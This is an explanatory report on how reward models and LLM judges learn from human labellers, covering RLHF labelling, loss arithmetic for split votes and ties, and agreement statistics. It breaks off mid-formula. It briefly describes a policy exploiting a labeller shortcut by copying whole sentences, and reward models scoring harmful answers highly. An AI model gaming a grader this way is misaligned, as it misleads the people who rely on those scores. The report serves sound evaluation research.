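# Whether reward models and LLM judges reproduce the judgments of human labellers

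## How human labels become automated graders

An automated grader is a model that scores or compares the answers of AI systems in place of a person. Developers use graders because training and testing a chatbot takes far more judgments than people can supply. Most graders learned, directly or indirectly, from people's earlier judgments. Those people had to decide questions that their instructions left open, and it is not obvious how many of those decisions the graders reproduce, exaggerate or miss.

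Automated graders are either reward models or LLM judges. Developers train a reward model on human preferences, and it takes a question and a response and returns a number. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, given written instructions to rate or compare responses. In this report, a "labeller" is a person whose ratings train or check a grader, and a "rater" can be a person or a machine.

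### From a labeller's screen to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, is the standard example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how contractors labelled the responses. A contractor saw a request, such as one to summarise a news article, along with four to nine model-written responses. The contractor gave each response a mark from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice or contained violent content, and then ranked the whole set. Each ranking yields six pairwise comparisons for four responses and thirty-six for nine.

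To make the reward model, the team took a language model (the base model), removed the final layer that produces words, and trained the rest to output a single number. For each pair, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the response the labeller preferred, r_l is the score of the other response, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that converts the gap between two scores into the chance that a labeller prefers one response to the other. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.4, the gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a labeller prefers the first. If the labeller did prefer the first, the loss is 0.37 and training changes the scores little. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is 1.17 and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

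The loss uses only the identity of the winner, not the labeller's marks out of seven, yes-or-no answers or reasons.

Developers then train the policy, the language model they want to improve. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. People supply only a small share of the judgments at this stage. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an earlier OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) collected at most 60,000 human judgments for a run in which the reward model scored two million answers.

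### Three decisions that the instructions leave open

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a short letter telling the landlord they won't pay rent until he repairs the heating. Response A is a firm, four-sentence letter saying so. Response B is a softer letter, followed by a paragraph warning that withholding rent can lead to eviction and suggesting a call to a tenants' advice line first.

The labeller has to decide what "helpful" means. OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations listed both answering the question the user meant to ask and avoiding long or rambling answers as part of being helpful. A labeller who thinks the tenant mainly wants to keep a warm home will lean to B on the first point and to A on the second. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic largely let workers use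 their own intuitions about both "helpful" and "harmful". For *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), Ji, Hong and colleagues at Peking University wrote a detailed rulebook and had workers judge helpfulness apart from safety. In one of the rulebook's worked examples, which compares two sets of directions for stealing corporate secrets, one set is rated more helpful because it is more concise.

The principles can also conflict. Response A might get the tenant evicted, and OpenAI counted bad real-world advice as a harm. Only for the final evaluations, OpenAI told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and outside "high stakes" fields such as legal advice. Labellers had to decide for themselves whether a letter to a landlord was legal advice. When OpenAI's contractors labelled the training data, which the reward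 model learned from, they put helpfulness first. A conscientious contractor could therefore have chosen A for the training set and B in the final evaluation. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, told their labellers that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another and that they would learn how to do it with practice.

Labellers seem to disagree more when they have to weigh principles against each other. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) found that workers agreed on 69.00% of pairs when asked about helpfulness alone, 66.53% when asked about safety alone, and 61.65% when they had to give one combined preference.

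The last decision is how to handle pairs where the labeller finds A and B equally good. OpenAI's ranking screen encouraged ties. Ziegler and colleagues required one pick out of four. Bai and colleagues let workers express how strongly they preferred a response and then discarded the weakest preferences, so their data contain no ties. Ji and colleagues told workers that a pair was "unmarkable" if it had no clear winner and only personal taste could decide. Under a forced choice, which allows exactly one answer, the labeller of the tenant pair must choose on some basis, perhaps length, tone or which response came first, and that pick then counts in the loss as much as a firm preference.

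### Who the labellers were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. It chose the contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. Anthropic recruited mostly Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. At one stage, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of its data. Its researchers chose whom to keep by the quality of their conversations with the model and did not check whether their judgments agreed with anyone else's.

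Ji and colleagues employed 28 full-time workers, who labelled with help from GPT-4. GPT-4 read each question and answer and gave the workers a recommended label with an analysis, which they considered before deciding. GPT-4 and the workers agreed 82.3% of the time, but this is weak evidence of independent agreement if the workers had seen GPT-4's advice when they chose those labels.

Five collections of labels come up again and again in research on graders:

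- HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of some 160,000 comparisons. In one part workers chose the more helpful response, and in the other they tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful one. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, selected it for study because safety researchers use it so widely.
- PKU-SafeRLHF holds 166,800 preference judgments, with separate verdicts on helpfulness and harmlessness and a combined one. Its safety label marks the safer of two responses, which need not be a safe one: when the team behind *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) ran the pairs past GPT-4o-mini, that model classed 82.2% of the "chosen" responses as unsafe.
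- HelpSteer2, which Nvidia published in 2024, has several people score each response from 0 to 4 on five qualities, among them correctness and verbosity.
- MultiPref, a 2024 dataset from the Allen Institute for AI, collects four people's verdicts on each pair, two from crowdworkers and two from people with relevant expertise.
- Chatbot Arena is a public website, opened in 2023, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both bad".

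The first attempts to get labellers to judge as researchers did went poorly. In the 2019 project, where two people choosing at random among four options would agree 25% of the time, an author and a labeller agreed 44% of the time on the happiest continuation of a story and 38% on the best summary of a Reddit post. Two authors agreed 62% and 61% of the time. (Ziegler and colleagues print 38% and 46% in their main text; their appendix assigns those figures to pairs of labellers.)

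The policy for Reddit posts learned to copy whole sentences 71% of the time, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. If so, the labellers' shortcut, which no instruction mentioned, passed through the reward model into the policy.

For the next project, Stiennon and colleagues trained labellers on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. When choosing between two summaries, labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, and both figures exclude pairs on which either person had no preference. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. This suggests that much of the disagreement was about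 interpretation, though discussion also makes people conform.

The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but OpenAI had screened them for agreement with its own staff, so the figure doesn't show how often people in general agree. Anthropic, which had not screened for agreement, found that its researchers agreed with its workers about 63% of the time. Both figures are raw percentages, whereas Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha subtract the agreement expected by chance.

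### Three kinds of grader

A reward model trained on a known dataset is the easiest grader to study because researchers can inspect the labels, alter them, retrain the model and see what changes. But the reward model is built from a base model that has already been trained extensively, and that earlier training may influence some of the reward model's judgments more than the labels do.

The same checks are possible with a fine-tuned judge. Developers make one by further training a language model on known human comparisons so that it writes a verdict, often with reasons.

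A prompted judge is a general model, such as one from the GPT or Claude family, that receives two responses and a set of criteria and has had no special training for the task. Its verdicts draw on text by a vast number of writers and on the work of contractors whose instructions and identities its maker has mostly not disclosed, so no one can compare its verdicts with those of the people who labelled its training data. Researchers can only hire a panel of people and check whether the judge agrees with them, which doesn't reveal the source of any agreement.

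In Constitutional AI, a language model rates responses against written principles. The philosopher Steve Coyne writes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) that the people who choose these principles put their own preferences into them. The model then, he says, applies the principles using what it learned from its training text, which may reflect independent moral thinking, community standards or a mixture.

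### What it would mean to reproduce people's judgments

A grader can resemble people to different degrees, listed below from weak to strong. Suppose 100 labellers see the tenant's two letters and 60 choose B.

| Level | What the grader matches | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Overall label rates | How often people use each label, such as "harmful" for 30% of responses | Which responses get the label |
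| The majority's pick | The more popular response on each item, here B | A 60–40 item and a 95–5 item count the same |
| The split of votes | The share of people behind each response, here 60% for B | Who is in the minority |
| An individual's picks | What one particular labeller chose, item after item | Why that person chose it |
| The weight of each reason | How much brevity, tone or a warning counts towards the verdict | Reasons that travel together, such as a warning and extra length |
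| Response to a controlled change | How far verdicts move when someone deletes the warning from B and leaves the rest alone | Changes that nobody has tried |

The order of the levels is rough, since a grader could react to the deleted warning as people do and still get the 60–40 split wrong. But the lower levels are easy to reach for the wrong reasons. A grader that always favours the longer response would pick B along with the majority, whatever the majority's reasons were. The data can also limit which levels can be tested. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons have a label from only one contractor, so they have no split of votes to reproduce. Later sections place each study on these levels.

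### Whether copying the labellers is the aim

A faithful copy of the labellers is only worth having on some views of what labellers are for. Coyne separates three.

On the *extension* view, labellers stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, and the designers may overrule them at will. Coyne places all three OpenAI projects under this view. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments". Copying the labellers therefore helps only to the extent that they judge as the designers would. By this standard, the 2019 reward model failed because it reproduced its labellers' judgments too closely.

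On the *evidence* view, labellers report on something outside themselves. If they are reporting on a fact, a grader should not inherit their shared mistakes. Bai and colleagues, whose project Coyne places under this heading, noticed that workers often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A grader that learned this preference would match the workers' judgments but be wrong. If labellers are reporting on what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive, the division of opinion is itself the finding, and a grader that returns only the majority's choice loses it.

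On the *authority* view, labellers' verdicts are binding because the labellers are a randomly drawn, representative group that acts as a small legislature. A grader that departs from their verdicts overrules people who had the right to decide. This is the strongest argument for copying labellers, but it also sets the strictest requirements for how they are chosen. Neither OpenAI's 40 contractors nor Anthropic's small core of prolific workers comes close to a representative sample.

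Coyne's sorting relies mainly on how each team described and justified its own choices, and real projects mix the views. OpenAI asked contractors to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not make clear whether they should judge on behalf of the company, themselves or the public. Coyne suggests that this vagueness may partly explain the low agreement among labellers, and calls for experiments on how instructions affect their judgments. A labeller who picks B for the tenant may be applying company policy, their own view of what is good for tenants, or a guess at what most people would want, and the label is the same in each case.

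## What training does with split votes and ties

If we assume unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, we can calculate which scores the training loss will produce when labellers disagree or have no preference. Real training doesn't meet these assumptions, but the calculation separates distortions caused by the training method from those caused by the labellers.

### Seven votes to three

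Written out for two responses A and B, the Bradley–Terry probability is

P(B beats A) = σ(r_B − r_A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_A)))

The loss for a pick is −log of its probability, and adding 5 to both scores changes nothing.

Suppose ten labellers compare the tenant's two letters, and seven pick B, the softer letter with the warning. Write d for B's score minus A's. If the developers train on all ten votes, the average loss is

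−0.7 log σ(d) − 0.3 log σ(−d)

The seven votes push the score gap d up and the three push it down. They balance where σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(7/3), or about 0.85, so the gap encodes the split of votes exactly. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves the general result that the loss equals a constant plus a penalty for every mismatch between the real split on a pair and the split that the scores imply. Therefore, if some set of scores reproduces all the splits, ideal training finds it.

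Many developers pool the votes and train only on the majority's pick. The loss is then −log σ(d), which keeps falling as the gap widens: 0.36 at a gap of 0.85, 0.05 at 3, and 0.007 at 5. Only regularisation, meaning any method that keeps scores small, such as a penalty on large ones, stops the gap from growing. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this drift towards certainty as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, the gap settles at about 2.1 if λ is 0.1, which implies that 89% of labellers prefer B, and at 3.9 if λ is 0.01, which implies 98%. These percentages depend on the engineer's choice of λ and not on how the votes split, so a unanimous pair would give the same ones.

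Nvidia removed much of the disagreement from its HelpSteer2 preference labels before training. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people judged most pairs of responses on a scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other. The team averaged the three most similar verdicts and rounded the result. It dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those three verdicts were far apart, and another 22% on which the average rounded to zero. Two slight votes for one response and one slight vote for the other round to zero, so a pair with those votes was dropped. Cohen's kappa rose from 0.49 to 0.88 over these steps, mostly because the team had removed the disagreement.

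Under both methods, a grader that reports only the higher-scoring response picks B every time. Over a hundred pairs that each split labellers 7–3, the grader never picks the less popular response, although it gets 30% of the labellers' votes. With training on every vote, the minority's votes show up only in the size of the gap between the two scores. Ten votes are also too few to estimate that gap reliably, because ten labellers would split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time even if the wider population were evenly divided.

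Some patterns of votes fit no set of scores. If labellers prefer letter B to A by 7–3 and A to a third letter, C, by 7–3, the gaps between the scores add up, so the model has to predict that 84% prefer B to C. If labellers in fact prefer C to B by 7–3, the best fit gives all three letters the same score, and the model predicts a tie for every pair despite the clear majorities. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), such cycles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons, as when labellers judge one pair by tone and another by length.

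### When neither response is better

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie. In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added one, reasoning that some judges cannot perceive a small difference and will declare a tie if it falls below a threshold. Their extension has one more parameter, θ, which is at least 1:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ·exp(r_B))

P(tie) = 1 − P(A beats B) − P(B beats A)

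Setting θ = 1 rules out ties and gives the original model. With θ = 2, two equally good responses tie a third of the time, and each wins a third of the time.

If a third of labellers prefer the longer response, a third prefer the shorter one, and a third find neither better, the result without a tie option depends on how the last group chooses. If they always pick the longer response, it wins two-thirds of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, for length alone. If they flip coins instead, each response wins half the time and the gap is zero.

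The same calculation works when one response really is better. The table uses θ = 2 throughout.

| True gap | Better wins / tie / worse wins | Learned gap, coin flips | Learned gap, ties go to the longer, better response | Learned gap, ties go to the longer, worse response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.69 | 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.62 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% / 27% / 16% | 0.90 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
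| 2 | 79% / 15% / 6% | 1.83 | 2.69 | 1.31 |

Breaking ties by coin flip shrinks every gap in score a little but never changes which response scores higher. Giving ties to the longer response raises its score relative to the shorter one by exactly ln θ, whatever the difference in quality. In the second row, half the labellers prefer the shorter response and only a fifth prefer the longer one, yet the reward model scores them equally because the undecided 30% were all counted as preferring the longer one.

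The size of the effect depends on θ, and the value of 2 was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate of 21.1% between closely matched models on Chatbot Arena. At that rate, θ would be near 1.5 and the length bonus near 0.43.

A fixed bonus can also exaggerate the labellers' habit. If three responses are equally good but differ in length, θ = 2, and every tie goes to the longer of the pair, then the longer response wins 67% of the time in every pairing. Scores cannot reproduce that, because the gap between the short and long responses must equal the gap from short to medium plus the gap from medium to long. The best fit makes each of those two smaller gaps 0.47, so the model predicts that 72% of labellers prefer the long response to the short one.

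### Are ties broken at random?

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) worked out the general coin-flipping case in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*. They assume that labellers follow the Rao–Kupper model and that a labeller forced to choose between tied responses picks each with equal probability. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the result then understates every preference by at most ln((1 + θ²)/2θ), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. They propose solving for the true gap during training and correcting the loss accordingly.

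Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest that the correction helps, though perhaps not for the reason they give. They trained a small model on HH-RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the comparisons and uses the policy's own probabilities as the scores. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 53.3% without the correction to 60.4% with θ = 5. But θ = 5 means that equally good responses tie two-thirds of the time, and when they had two language models mark the ties in HH-RLHF, one marked about 0.5% of pairs and the other about 2%. With θ set for so many ties, the correction may help simply because it requires a wider gap between the winner's score and the loser's.

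The assumption that labellers break ties at random fails when their instructions include a tie-breaking rule. In its guidelines, Nvidia gave labellers no tie option, to discourage fence-sitting, and told them to prefer the shorter of two answers that were otherwise tied. Following that rule builds a preference for brevity into the labels. Style can also be a tie-breaker where ties are allowed, as in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), whose annotators could consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only when two responses were equal on the main criteria.

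Nvidia's filter makes matters worse because it removes random tie-breaking but keeps the systematic kind. If three labellers choose at random between tied responses, they will usually disagree, and their slight preferences will average out near zero, so the filter drops the pair. If all three follow the shorter-answer rule, they agree and the pair stays. Wang and colleagues found that labellers still shared a preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had earned the same helpfulness score. They took this as a sign that comparisons capture finer differences than ratings do, but the shorter-answer rule would also produce this kind of agreement.

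Other evidence suggests that slight preferences are closer to random choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 cases (58.6%) where they had called it slightly better. A person who always chose the shorter response would have repeated nearly every choice. With only 29 judgments, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%, and these people also had an "about the same" option, which they should have used for real ties.

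Some tie-breaking habits are systematic for the labeller but random for the reward model. A labeller may always pick the second response when undecided, but the reward model scores each response without information about its position on the screen. If the developers shuffle the order, that habit picks the winner at random. Nvidia's labellers favoured the second response, most clearly among slight preferences: 18.5% of all tasks had a slight preference for the second response and 14.8% for the first. However, the separate helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, so the second responses may have been better. A tie-breaking habit matters for training if it follows something visible in the text, such as length, tone or formatting.

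Software also breaks ties. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found two answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois that both scored 8.5 in a widely used version of UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. The dataset still marks one as preferred and the other as rejected.

### Training that accepts ties

Developers usually discard ties before training. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta discarded pairs of similar responses before training its language model Llama 3 with DPO. Whether this distorts the estimated reward gap between two responses depends on why people declare ties. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2, discarding ties inflates a true gap of 1 to 1.31. Under Roger Davidson's 1970 model, ties reduce both responses' shares of the vote by the same proportion, so discarding them leaves the gap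 at 1.

Chen and colleagues built both models into DPO. In their versions, a pair with a clear winner still widens the gap between the two responses' scores, while a pair marked as a tie pulls the gap towards zero. Ordinary DPO keeps favouring whichever tied response the data lists as the winner, even when the two scores are equal. The team tested their versions on translation and on summaries of Reddit posts. For the translation task, they generated 32 candidates for each sentence and used BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality, to choose a clear pair (the best and worst) and a tied pair (the two closest in quality). Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered performance on both tasks, but adding them to the versions that treated them as ties did not.

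Guo and colleagues use a similar objective, based on the Rao–Kupper formula, and report that it predicts preferences better than DPO. It also beats DPO on data without ties, so part of the gain must come from something other than how it handles ties. The most likely source is the wider gap that the formula requires between the scores of the two responses when one is a clear winner.

All three teams trained on ties that came from models rather than human labellers. Chen and colleagues used BLEURT and a DPO model to identify ties, Guo and colleagues used GPT-4's scores, and Liu and colleagues used two language models. Liu and colleagues name the lack of human ties as their main limitation. The experiments show that the new objectives can use a tie label, but not whether human ties fit the assumptions behind the formulas. A labeller may declare a tie because two responses are equally good, or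 because one is more helpful and the other safer.

### When the labellers differ in ways the model cannot see

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied how reward models rank many responses when labellers differ for reasons missing from the data ("hidden context"), such as their income, their values or the instructions they received. They proved that a standard reward model then ranks responses by a voting rule called Borda count, which here means by each response's average share of the vote over all possible opponents.

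The loss is lowest when each response's predicted win rates, added up over all its opponents, equal the total of its real win rates. A response with a higher score has higher predicted win rates, so ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

This can overturn a majority. Suppose 60 of 100 labellers prefer the tenant's softer letter, B, to the firm letter, A. Now add letter C, a clumsily worded copy of A. The 60 rank the letters B, A, C. The other 40, who want firmness above all, rank them A, C, B. The average win rates are:

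- A: 70% (40% against B and 100% against C)
- B: 60% (60% against each)
- C: 20% (40% against B and none against A)

The fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks response A first, although labellers prefer B to both A and C by 60–40. It scores A about 0.31 above B, which implies that 58% of labellers prefer A to B, when only 40% do. Without C in the data, the model would have ranked B first, even though labellers' views of A and B would have been the same. The order therefore depended on which responses the developers chose to compare.

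Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of votes go against mentioning the grants, the reward model learns to score a response that mentions them ln 4, or about 1.39, lower than one that doesn't. The benefit to the few who need the money may far outweigh the irritation of the rest, but the votes don't record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons alone. They also prove that the reward model does rank responses by average benefit if the hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every response.

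Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They assume that each user follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter β sets how reliably users pick the option that benefits them more. If each user gives one comparison and β = 5, no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average benefit. When β is large, standard reward modelling guarantees at most about half as much as the best method. If training must also keep the policy close to the model it started from, the share that reward modelling guarantees can shrink exponentially as β grows, or fall to almost nothing, depending on how the developers choose pairs for comparison. These are worst cases over all conceivable populations, so they do not show how an ordinary population would fare.

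HH-RLHF offers a real case of hidden context, because a standard reward model is not told which labels reward helpfulness and which harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one model on each part and one on both. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into harmful answers, each with a safe response and a harmful one. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response higher on 52.4% of prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%. No labeller had weighed the two principles against each other to reach that last figure. The mixture of the data did it for them. (The same team also built reward models that give each response a range of scores, to expose such conflicts.)

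The theorem assumes that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) notes that the result may fail otherwise. It also requires a reward model that can assign any score to any response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that models restricted to linear scoring cannot implement Borda count. Finally, the theorem counts an undecided labeller as half a vote for each side, which is the coin-flipping assumption again.

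### From unlimited data to real labels

In theory, a reward model learns systematic tie-breaking as a preference, while random tie-breaking only weakens the preferences that exist. Real training differs from the theory mainly because each pair has so few votes. Most InstructGPT comparisons have a single label, and the loss keeps widening the gap between the two responses' scores, just as it does for a pair with a majority label. The model can recover a 7–3 split only by treating many similar pairs alike, and the base model's earlier training influences which pairs count as similar. Close calls are the hardest to recover, since Pukdee and colleagues show that preferences with small gaps take more data to learn.

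A reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot learn a tie-breaking rule such as "choose the shorter response, but only if the two are otherwise equal". It can learn a bonus for brevity, but that bonus applies to every response, including those that are longer because they contain a necessary warning. An LLM judge that reads both responses together could in principle follow the rule as written.

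Researchers cannot tell from forced choices alone whether a grader has learned to value length or only to break ties in favour of the longer response. Under the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2, a labeller who is indifferent to length but gives every tie to the longer response picks it with the same probability as a labeller who never ties and adds 0.69 to its log-odds for being longer. To tell the two apart, researchers need to show the same people the same pairs with a tie option.

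## How agreement between human and automated raters is measured

Most evidence on automated graders comes from comparing their verdicts with people's on the same items. Researchers usually report agreement as a single number, but the same verdicts can score high or low depending on the formula, and the number means little unless it is compared with how well human raters agree with each other.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

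Suppose a person and an LLM judge each read 100 chatbot responses and answer yes or no to the question "Is this response safe?"

| | Judge says yes | Judge says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person says yes | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Person says no | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a person and an LLM judge each label the same 100 responses as safe or unsafe. They give the same label to 81 responses, so percent agreement is 81%, but the judge flags only 3 of the 15 responses that the person calls unsafe. A judge that called every response safe without reading any would have higher percent agreement, at 85%.

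Cohen's kappa, a formula from 1960, corrects for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random while keeping their own rates of yes and no. By chance, both would label 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5% of responses yes and 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% no, so p_e is 0.78 and kappa is 0.03/0.22, or about 0.14. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and the judge that labels every response yes has a kappa of 0.

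Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If both raters had said yes half the time, the same 81% agreement would give a kappa of 0.62. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, count this "kappa paradox" among the strongest criticisms of the measure. Randolph's kappa avoids it by assuming that every label is equally likely, so it also gives 0.62 for the table above. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, suggest choosing a measure to suit the purpose. If the aim is to learn which of two models people prefer, and one wins nearly every time, disagreement about the rare losses may not matter, and Randolph's kappa fits better. If the rare label is the important one, as "unsafe" is here, the lower kappa is more informative.

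Many researchers interpret kappa using a 1977 scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.14 is "slight" agreement and 0.62 is "substantial". In many fields, researchers expect a kappa of at least 0.6 before they trust a dataset. Wong and colleagues consider such thresholds unreasonable for subjective tasks. Kappa between people is typically only 0.2 to 0.4 when they judge whether online comments are toxic, and 0.3 to 0.5 in preference tests.

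### Ratings, rankings and larger panels

On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa counts the size of each disagreement, usually as the squared difference between the ratings:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed disagreement) / (average disagreement expected by chance)

Kappa estimates chance agreement by pairing every rating by one rater with every rating by the other, regardless of item. Suppose a person rates five responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a slightly more generous judge rates them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5. They match exactly on one response in five, which is the rate expected by chance, so unweighted kappa is 0. The average squared difference between their ratings is 0.8, against 4.0 expected by chance, so quadratically weighted kappa is 1 − 0.8/4.0 = 0.8. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the responses,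 is 0.97.

A correlation can't detect a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. This hardly matters for a reward model, because only the gaps between its scores count, but it matters for a judge that decides whether a response meets a fixed standard. Equal ratings also cause problems for rank correlations. If a rater gives 100 items marks from 1 to 5, at least 20 must get the same mark, and statisticians disagree about how to handle so many ties.

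The choice of coefficient can change the conclusion. Elangovan and colleagues compared people's ratings of how relevant summaries were with those from G-Eval, a grader based on GPT-4. The Spearman correlation with people's median rating was 0.53, which many researchers would call moderate, but Krippendorff's alpha was 0.25, which most would reject as too low. The correlation can also depend on how a judge's repeated ratings are combined. For another judge, on summaries where all three people agreed, it was 0.49 using the median of the judge's ratings and 0.60 using the mean.

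Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as weighted kappa but accepts any number of raters and tolerates missing ratings. It also computes chance agreement from all the raters' labels pooled. If the person had called 50 of 100 responses safe and the judge 90, and the person had also labelled the judge's 10 "unsafe" responses unsafe, kappa would be 0.20 and alpha about 0.05. Alpha is lower because it treats the raters as interchangeable and so counts the difference in how often they answer "safe" as further disagreement, whereas kappa takes each rater's rate as given.

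Researchers designed agreement coefficients to catch random human error, which changes when someone repeats the labelling. Elangovan and colleagues argue that the assumption of random error fails when people are compared with machines, because an LLM judge's errors tend to recur in the same places. A coefficient can't distinguish these recurring errors from a difference of opinion.

### What exact-match figures hide

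*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) reports tests of 21 judges on three benchmarks, with the models' reasoning mostly switched off. The best known of the three, MT-Bench, has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot responses, each with a human verdict of A, B or tie. The judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement rate.

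Norman and colleagues report 85% exact agreement but a kappa of 0.48. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, accounts for only part of it. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one in three, and 85% would correspond to a kappa of 0.78. Their exact-match figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges picking a winner in those pairs. On RewardBench, where every pair has a designated winner, the best judge's 95.6% corresponds to a kappa of 0.90, close to what a chance rate of one in two would give.

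The ranking of judges also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct answers. The kappas on MT-Bench were so close that tiny differences moved a judge several places.

Repeatability is weak evidence of a judge's quality. The small model Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (alpha of 0.992), but it chose the response in the same position in about 69% of comparisons, even though it saw every pair in both orders. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge by reporting kappa, swapping the order of the responses, repeating each run at least three times and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers.

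### Why a judge can seem to beat people

Even a well-chosen coefficient should be compared fairly with the agreement between humans. Suppose two people each answer a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), so they agree 68% of the time.

Suppose a judge is also right 80% of the time and, as in many studies, is compared with the majority of the three people. The majority is right 89.6% of the time, because the other two usually outvote one person's mistake. The judge agrees with the majority 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74% of the time. It appears to beat the people by six points, although it is only as accurate as each of them. A judge that was right only 73% of the time would match the 68% agreement between two people.

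A fourth person of the same ability would also agree with the majority 74% of the time and is therefore the fair comparison. Testing one of the original three against the majority makes human agreement look too high, at 84%, because each of them helped to form that majority.

The example assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. When they share a mistake, the majority label reflects it, and a judge scores higher by making the same mistake. Anthropic's team noticed, for instance, that labellers liked responses with broken web links.

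### Treating the judge as an extra rater

One remedy is to drop the pooled label and compare the judge with each person separately. In the example, that gives 68% for the judge and 68% for the people. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, took this approach at Nvidia with 54 judges. Three people and each judge compared 1,994 chatbot answers with reference answers, and the people marked each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The team first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average mark, which 36 judges reached. It then calculated

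z = (κ_judge − μ_human) / σ_human

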